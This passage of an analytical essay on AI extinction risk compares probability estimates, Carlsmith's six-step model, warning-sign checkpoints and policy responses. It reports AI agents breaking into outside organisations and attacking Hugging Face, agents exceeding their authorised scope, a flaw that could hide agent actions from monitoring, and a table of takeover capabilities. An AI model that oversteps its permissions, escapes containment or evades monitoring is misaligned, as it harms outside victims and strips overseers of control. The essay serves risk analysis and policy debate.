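| Controlling physical equipment through computers | Partly shown | Human hackers have done it; AI has attacked industrial controls in a simulation |
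| Getting people to help | Partly shown | AI raised more in donations than professional canvassers; no case of people knowingly helping it to kill on a large scale |
| Creating a pathogen or combination that kills nearly everyone it infects | Hypothetical | RAND thinks it could probably be designed; Anthropic says its models have not reached novel weapons |
| Making enough heat-trapping gas without anyone stopping it | Hypothetical | The gases exist, but nobody has made them on anything like that scale |
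| Running power, repairs and factories without people | Hypothetical | Some factories run unattended for weeks, with parts and electricity that people supply |
| Reaching people who have isolated themselves | Hypothetical | Isolation protected American Samoa in 1918 |
| Pursuing extinction, or a goal that makes the planet uninhabitable | Hypothetical | The published reasoning of the July agents concerns passing a test |

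## Can the probability of extinction be estimated?

Several of the steps from controlling computers to killing everyone are hypothetical, yet people regularly give a single probability for the whole sequence. Hubinger puts the probability of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. The median superforecaster in a large tournament put it at 0.38 percent by 2100. These two estimates contradict each other, because extinction by 2100 can't be less likely than extinction by 2036. But many estimates that seem to disagree measure different things, since some are for extinction, others are for takeover or mass death, and some apply only if nobody slows AI development.

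### Where the numbers come from

The best-known figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and reported in 2023. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The rest were experts, some of them in AI. Participants made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. They could not be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so for distant dates the institute rewarded them for accurately predicting one another's forecasts.

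The tournament counted extinction as AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts with the institute, gives medians of 0.38 percent by 2100 for superforecasters and 3 percent for AI experts. For a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, the medians were 2.13 and 12 percent. Both groups apparently expected most catastrophes on that scale to leave at least 5,000 people alive.

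Those forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In May and June 2026 the institute asked another panel a similar question for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert estimated a 2 percent chance that an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. The estimate rises to 10 percent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

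AI systems now make such forecasts too. Tim Harford, an economist who writes for the Financial Times, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook of 2026, in which AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050. An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Alexander tried one for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asking whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It read 16 websites in two minutes and gave a probability of 7 percent after five minutes. Such a system could easily find the human estimates of AI risk, so its agreement with them might not be independent evidence.

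It is also unclear how good these systems are. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses, found that top human forecasters were still beating individual bots in May. An earlier test by the institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, the kind governments need answered, such as how a new law would change the chance of a disaster.

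Headlines about "catastrophe" may refer to something much smaller than extinction or a billion deaths. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). In that study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths (a million is about one person in every 8,300), more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

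Individual researchers mostly give personal judgements. In September Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, according to Infobae. In November he gave no figures for those periods, but he put the chance of takeover on the fastest and easiest path at 50 percent.

| Source | Event | By when | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
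| Superforecasters (Hadshar) | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% | Median after team debate |
| AI experts (Hadshar) | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% | Median after team debate |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid | Median of a survey |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook (Harford) | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Below 5% | AI forecasters |
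| Expert panel (IDM) | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or grave damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks | Three anonymous rounds |
| Carlsmith (2021) | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | About 5% | Product of six estimates |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% | Personal judgement |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% | Personal judgement |
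| Christiano, November | Takeover, if developers take the fastest path | No date given | About 50% | Personal judgement |

Estimates as far apart as 50 percent and 0.4 percent can be compatible. Suppose someone accepts Christiano's 50 percent chance of takeover if the world takes the fastest path, but thinks the world has only a one in five chance of taking that path, sees no risk of takeover otherwise, and thinks one takeover in 25 would kill everyone. The resulting probability of extinction is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.4 percent, almost the same as the median superforecaster's. Christiano would agree with the 50 percent figure but reject the other assumptions, since he thinks the risk stays exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

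Christiano's figures are also easy to misquote. Mowshowitz reports Patel's summary that, without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. That is the chance that such a system will exist, and the chance that it will overthrow the government must be lower.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Most of these estimates arrive without any working. Carlsmith broke his into six steps and asked how likely each was by 2070 if the earlier ones had come true:

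1. Developers can feasibly build systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness: 65 percent.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80 percent.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40 percent.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, for instance more than $1 trillion: 65 percent.
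5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 percent.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

Multiplying them gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The resulting probability of existential catastrophe is about 5 percent. Estimating the risk of extinction requires a seventh factor, the chance that the systems in charge would kill everyone or let everyone die. If that chance were one half, the probability of extinction from this cause would be about 2.5 percent.

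Someone who dismisses the danger because no such agent exists is mainly doubting that developers can build one. Suppose that they can, and that the incentives are certain too. Both factors become 1:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

If potentially dangerous agents are feasible and people want them, the risk in Carlsmith's model roughly doubles, to 10 percent. The fact that these agents don't exist yet therefore lowers his estimate by only about half. In the other 90 percent of cases, no existential catastrophe follows. Developers might find it easy enough to make the systems safe, the failures might stay small, or people might recover control after a trillion-dollar disaster.

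Today's agents do not justify setting both the feasibility and incentives factors to 1. The incentives look close to certain, since companies already sell agents and train them to persist. But feasibility requires all three properties in one system, and there is little evidence of strategic awareness. Nothing in the published reasoning of OpenAI's agents shows them planning around the advantages of holding power over people. Even someone who took these gaps seriously could put each factor at 95 percent by 2070, which would make the total about 9 percent, so whether today's agents already qualify makes little difference to the result.

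The date when AI systems qualify could matter more, because the other factors depend on it. Carlsmith put the probability that safe systems are much harder to build at only 40 percent, partly because "50 years is a long time to make progress". If dangerous systems arrive in 2028, researchers will have had seven years. Raising that factor to 70 percent, with feasibility and incentives still at 100 percent, brings the total to about 17 percent. Carlsmith wrote that the arrival of sufficiently advanced systems would raise his numbers, and by May 2022 his overall estimate had passed 10 percent.

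### Factors that rise and fall together

Multiplying the estimates is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith warns that people find this hard to imagine, so they may treat the steps as more independent than they are.

Suppose that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that a disaster requires three steps. If control is hard, each step has an 80 percent chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 20 percent chance. A forecaster who considers the steps separately gives each one 50 percent and multiplies them to get 12.5 percent. But if the first step happens, control is probably hard, so the next two become more likely. The correct answer is the average of 0.8³ (51.2 percent) and 0.2³ (0.8 percent), which is 26 percent, about twice the forecaster's estimate.

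In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates models how uncertain each factor is and estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent. Bates warns that "means are misleading", because we more probably than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. In the example above, too, there is an even chance that the risk is below 1 percent. But people who have to decide now can't tell which world they are in, so the figure that matters for them is the average of 26 percent.

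Long chains of estimates can also understate the risk. Forecasters hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step tends to lower the total. Carlsmith also left out routes that skip one of his steps, and said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for them. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) instead classifies the ways humanity might survive and uses them to roughly estimate the probability of doom. This approach may help people notice dangers or safeguards they had overlooked, but it still relies on judgement about each survival story.

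Small changes to the inputs also change the result a lot. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five figures by ten points would give 12 percent, and lowering each by ten points would give just under 2 percent. Few people could say with confidence that a premise about the politics and technology of 2070 has a 40 percent chance of being true rather than 50 percent.

### What the forecasters disagree about

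A survey after the tournament provides a second test of how much the estimates depend on dangerous systems arriving. The institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human workers fully and cheaply, or to transform the economy as profoundly. With that assumption, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2 to 6 percent among the AI experts.

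So the arrival of such AI raised the risk by a factor of about three or four, but it left a sixfold gap between the groups, so they disagreed about more than when powerful AI would come. Hadshar lists some of the arguments that divided the teams. Sceptics said AI would have little reason to make the great effort of killing millions of people in remote places, while others said an AI might need to succeed only once.

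Some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI progress that occurred on four tests, while AI experts gave it 24.6 percent. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July 2025.

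This is a good reason to distrust the 0.38 percent as a forecast made today, since it presumably included a lot of doubt about whether advanced AI would come. But correcting for that doubt raises the superforecasters' estimate only to about 1 percent. Their record on AI progress is much weaker evidence of whether they are right that people would survive advanced AI. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk, so it could not say which group to believe.

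The institute asked the superforecasters and the experts how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters' estimates of the danger were a tenth of the experts'.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor object to any use of these estimates in public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), published in their newsletter, they say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by counting similar past events, deriving it from a reliable theory, or pointing to a good forecasting record.

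Nobody has the kind of evidence about AI that insurers and astronomers use to estimate other risks. Insurers count past accidents. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Forecasters have used the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as comparisons for AI, but these provide little evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

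Harford thinks it helps that the Automatic AI Risks Outlook also covers smaller disasters, because people can observe those and perhaps learn something about larger ones. This kind of inference is more reliable for asteroids, since large ones obey the same physics as small ones, whereas a future AI may behave quite differently from today's. titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably put the chance of extinction very low, but would describe current technology rather than the systems people are worried about.

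A good forecasting record doesn't show that someone can estimate extinction risk either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who also knows it but never gives an estimate below 1 percent. The second would report a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. Their scores would differ only on such rare events, and only slightly, so under a standard scoring rule it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better, which is more than anyone will ever make about extinction.

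They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because in some circles people give a high p(doom) to show commitment. Carlsmith admits that the people he talks to most about these questions are heavily selected for worrying about them. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group too and may share their own biases. Narayanan and Kapoor say that superforecasters' numbers deserve weight if anyone's do. The institute later found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that the superforecasters were worse on AI, which weakens that claim.

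Narayanan and Kapoor reposted the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, writing that the estimates had become no more rigorous. They object that officials see a percentage and assume that a tested method produced it. They do not reject forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel. People also react differently to the same percentage. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent.

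Harford doubts that even an accurate number would help much. He describes planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They may have got the total right, but they had not thought seriously about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew p(doom) was 7 percent would not know whether to guard laboratories, inspect data centres or protect the power grid.

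Vermeer also distrusts the motives for making predictions, such as gaining attention and a reputation. He retells a story from *Prophecy* (2026), by the philosopher Carissa Véliz, about an astrologer whom King Louis XI of France planned to execute. When the king asked the astrologer to predict when he himself would die, the astrologer answered that it would be three days before the king. Vermeer's criticism that forecasts of extinction are prophecies is more useful, because it concerns whether anyone can test them. A forecaster's motives may explain why he publishes a number, but they don't show whether it is too high.

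### What is left of "speculative"

The critics are right about the method, and Christiano largely agrees with them. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says he has no quantitative model and no comparable class of events, and that any number is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion". Hinton likewise told the BBC that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

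But a minister who allows a company to train a more powerful model is still betting that the risk is low enough, even if she never writes down a percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, a reader named Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate that risk.

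They could answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom, and that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. That works well for cheap measures such as better security. It helps less with expensive ones such as halting the largest training runs, which might be sensible if the chance of extinction is one in ten but foolish if it is one in a million.

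Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that experts' subjective judgements may be the best evidence available, but tells policymakers that they need not ask for them as probabilities. However, replacing a number with a phrase such as "high risk" makes disagreements harder to find without making the judgement better founded. Carlsmith offers his numbers mainly to communicate his best guesses and help people disagree productively. A critic can, for example, dispute his 40 percent for permanent loss of power while accepting everything else.

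Extinction by AI is therefore speculative, both because it is unproven and because nobody can reliably estimate its probability. The lack of a tested method counts against the superforecasters' 0.38 percent as much as against Hubinger's 10 percent. So anyone who calls extinction improbable needs a reason other than a forecast, such as evidence that developers can keep capable systems safe or that some people would survive whatever those systems did.

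## Is it safe to wait for warning signs?

A government that cannot estimate the chance of extinction could watch for signs that the danger is growing and put off expensive measures until it sees them. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers made the case for this in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema magazine in 2023. They accept that a rogue superintelligence could in principle kill everyone, but consider it extremely unlikely. They argue that people would first have to pass several "checkpoints", at each of which they could change course.

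### The checkpoints

In past extinctions, one species has wiped out another by competing for the same resources, hunting it, or changing the climate or habitat it depends on. Richards and colleagues think AI cannot yet do any of these by itself. People supply its electricity and chips. It has no weapons unless people give it some, and it adds to global warming only as fast as people build data centres. A checkpoint is a point at which one of these conditions would start to change.

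| Checkpoint | By December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion of the data centres AI runs on | Passed many times | Companies have built far more of them since 2023, though people still approve and build each one |
| Major steps towards an automated economy | Partly passed | Agents write software and some factories run unattended for weeks, but people still do most physical work |
| Automation of everything AI needs, from mines and shipping to power plants and chip factories | Not reached | AI depends on human workers at every stage |
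| Autonomous weapons of mass destruction | Partly passed | Russia says it has tested Poseidon, an unmanned torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead; no government has said that it lets AI decide on a nuclear launch |

The third row is the most reassuring, since an AI that needs people has a reason to keep them alive. But full automation would be a poor warning sign, because that protection ends once automation is complete. People would have to act at one of the earlier steps, and those steps look harmless. For example, a port buys driverless trucks because they are cheaper, and nobody involved considers the risk to human survival.

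An AI might also get past a checkpoint by persuading people to build what it needs. Richards and colleagues reply that the best defence is to deal with the manipulation that already exists, for instance by teaching people to recognise it, as companies do with fraudulent emails. This would help against crude tricks, but not when people did not know what their work was for.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) separate the checkpoints that come before a superintelligence exists from those that come after, and doubt that the later ones would work. A superintelligence could earn money by trading, break into the systems it needed and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This argument assumes that software could turn intelligence into physical power, which nobody has shown.

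Swoboda and colleagues' doubts about the earlier checkpoint do not depend on that assumption. Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one", but they point out that people can follow it only if they recognise what they are about to build. New abilities have appeared in models without warning, and developers understand little of how their models work. Even if one company recognised the danger, its competitors would have to agree to stop too.

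### Enough time to respond

Waiting works only if a sign leaves enough time to act on it:

time from the recognised sign to the harm > time to decide + lead time

Nobody knows how much warning AI would give, but people can at least measure how long their own responses take.

The governor of Illinois signed a law in July 2026 requiring AI audits, which start in 2028, about 18 months later. If time horizons (the length of task that a model completes half the time) double every four months, they would grow about 23-fold in 18 months. If a model had a 12-hour horizon when the governor signed the law, its successors would have a horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, when the audits started. This calculation doesn't include the time legislators spent debating the law.

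The trend may not hold. Progress could stall or speed up, and if horizons doubled every seven months, as they did from 2019 to early 2025, they would grow only about sixfold in the same period. Longer tasks also don't necessarily mean greater danger. A model that can do seven weeks of bookkeeping is not 23 times as dangerous as one that can do 12 hours of it. Still, legislators who write a rule for today's models should expect auditors to apply it to very different ones.

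Richards and colleagues could answer that their checkpoints are decades away, so 18 months is plenty. That is a fair reply about automated mines and shipping, but a much weaker one if an AI could do irreversible damage while it still depended on people. The checkpoint that matters would then come earlier and might not be on their list.

AI companies could also meet the condition by pausing the training of more capable models when a sign appears, to buy time. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading company paused, and infer that the companies are unlikely to act responsibly when more is at stake.

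### What the warnings of 2026 led to

At first, events in 2026 seemed to prove them right. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Then OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose own models had broken into outside organisations during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

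On 20 September an OpenAI research model got limited access to the internet, and the company paused again. This time it also stopped most other work in which its most capable models used tools. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their closed environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

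So Swoboda and colleagues were too pessimistic. Companies did stop when they saw agents misbehave, even though stopping set them back somewhat. But these were easy cases. The victims could see the break-ins, OpenAI owned the computers its agents ran on, and it did not have to persuade a rival. It also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, The Straits Times reported.

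Amodei called for more than pausing after incidents. His essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment. Yet on 5 November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before.

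At the end of November, Anthropic postponed pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, on its next model until at least January, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards first. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to securing them, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued.

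If horizons double every four months, they grow by about a quarter in six weeks, so even a complete industry-wide halt of that length would hold back only that much progress. The delay will be more useful if the engineers use it to fix problems that would otherwise have remained. Anthropic says it has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, though outsiders cannot easily tell how many mattered.

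Some observers suspect another motive for the delay. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argues that a race to spend billions on ever larger models may be a poor sales pitch. Anthropic first sold shares to the public 11 days before it announced the delay. A slowdown that also suits investors can still make a model safer, but it may end when it stops suiting them. Anthropic gave up a promise to pause in February, so it was no longer bound by that promise when it delayed training in November. Anyone who waits for a warning sign is therefore relying on what a few companies choose to do when it comes.

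Governments have mostly left the choice to AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House announced an accord with six technology companies on 29 September, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The voluntary accord provides for internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make it binding.

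The accord has at least moved quickly. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines agreed on 3 December: each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The standards are due about four months after signature, compared with 18 months for the first audits in Illinois. But hiring an auditor is only the start of an audit. The companies say only that they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date, and nobody can fine them if they don't.

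Amodei thinks only a law can ensure every company complies. According to UA.News, he wants companies to assess the risks before each new training run, and he wants a regulator that can ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also lists a "speed limit" meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These are proposals, and even if Congress adopted them, companies would still need time to comply.

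### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Richards and colleagues think that acting early has a drawback because it takes attention away from other issues. Governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems, so work on a rogue superintelligence leaves less time to address surveillance, biased decisions and the effect of AI on jobs. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that *Nature*'s editors made the same complaint in 2023, when they urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

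Richards and colleagues cite the world's low spending on stopping asteroids as an example of people sensibly neglecting an existential risk. People can afford to spend little on deflection because somebody has already paid for the telescopes that astronomers used to find and track nearly all the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Astronomers know that none of these is due to hit in the coming decades, but nobody has a comparable catalogue of dangerous AI systems.

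Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction stories make people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with a total of 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. In each experiment, three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, either about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

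The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

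In the second experiment, however, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing, the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger third experiment found no such drop, so chance is a reasonable explanation for the earlier one.

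This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not displace people's other worries. We can infer little from it about the effects of years of such coverage, and even less about legislatures. Survey respondents can worry about every risk at once, but a minister with one bill and a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers could compare how regulators and funders divided their time and money before and after extinction became a prominent subject.

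The available examples don't show much crowding out of present harms by concern about catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against faked videos and images and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's colleagues on the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, but the governor's decisions are public record. American states considered about 700 AI bills that year and passed dozens.

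People who want action on extinction risk may do better by talking about nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rose when messages dealt with harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

### The case against drastic measures

Legislators can pass laws against both AI-generated pornography and dangerous training runs. It is harder to answer objections to measures that would do real damage if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

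Richards and colleagues compare the demand for such measures to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. They ask why anyone who finds extinction by AI plausible does not want to stop all AI research or bomb data centres, and suspect that most researchers privately think the risk is remote. That doesn't follow, because someone can take the risk seriously and still reject measures that could do great harm themselves, just as a patient can take an illness seriously and refuse an operation that might kill him.

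The comparison does fit one kind of argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp criticise people who multiply a small chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future lives. The product will outweigh any present injustice, however speculative the chance. They also object that human rights do not fit into the calculation, and that it hides how little anyone knows.

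But the case for acting early doesn't depend on counting future generations. A 1 percent chance of killing the 8.3 billion people now alive amounts to 83 million expected deaths. At one in a million, the figure is 8,300, roughly the number of people who die on the world's roads in two and a half days. The estimate depends almost entirely on the probability assumed, so the complaint about false precision still applies.

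Müller and Spielkamp say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, and they object more to how people set priorities than to any particular restriction. They dislike it when people treat superintelligence as inevitable, because the question then becomes how to make it safe rather than whether anyone should build it. This criticism applies to companies that say they must build it first, but hardly to people who want those companies to stop.

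In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject "nonproliferation", meaning limits on who can have powerful AI, such as export controls, bans on freely downloadable models, or the kind of licences that Russell wants. They argue that malicious developers would ignore the licences, and that as training became cheaper, governments would have to watch more and more people to enforce the limits. And if most products relied on a handful of approved models, an attacker who found a flaw in one could exploit it in every product built on it, as computer worms exploited flaws in Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

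Only a few companies can now afford to train the most capable models, and they need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. If training gets cheaper, limits that governments could enforce today will become impractical. Anyone who thinks such limits might one day be necessary has a reason not to wait.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

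They acknowledge that some forms of resilience, such as releasing models openly so that defenders everywhere can use them, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend these forms cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. This is also a plan to wait for signs, so it has to meet the same condition. Even if a government changes its policy within a year, it cannot recall a model that a million people have already downloaded.

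### Measures that help on either view

Other measures would be useful whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or a threat to everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor call them "no regret" policies.

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against a future dangerous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Regulators learn which products fail and whom they hurt | Outsiders hear of escapes and deception while they are still small |
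| Stronger network security | Hospitals and banks are harder to attack | An escaped agent finds fewer computers it can use |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff can report unsafe products | Staff can report a dangerous model before its release |
| Screening orders for biological materials | Terrorists have more trouble making a pathogen | An AI has more trouble getting a laboratory to make one |

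Incident reporting does the most to make waiting safer, because nobody can respond to a warning sign they haven't heard about. If OpenAI had been required to report the message-board alert of 27 June within a week, a regulator could have asked questions by 4 July, a week before the attack on Hugging Face. The rule would have to define reportable events clearly, because OpenAI let the test continue after the alert and might not have considered it worth reporting. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which suggests that most incidents had gone unreported.

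Governments could also shorten the time they need to respond. A legislature could pass a law now that would take effect only if independent testers found, say, that a model could copy itself to outside computers and keep running there. In the meantime, officials could write the standards and train the inspectors. This would cost much less than halting AI development, and companies would lose little if the warning sign never appeared.

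Anthropic's old pledge also said in advance when the company would pause, and the company withdrew it when competition made it expensive. A legislature could repeal a law under the same pressure, but it would have to act in public, and no company could repeal the law alone. The two camps would still argue about what should trigger the law. Sceptics would want a sign that was very unlikely to be a false alarm, while people who expect a takeover within three years would want one that came early enough to be useful.
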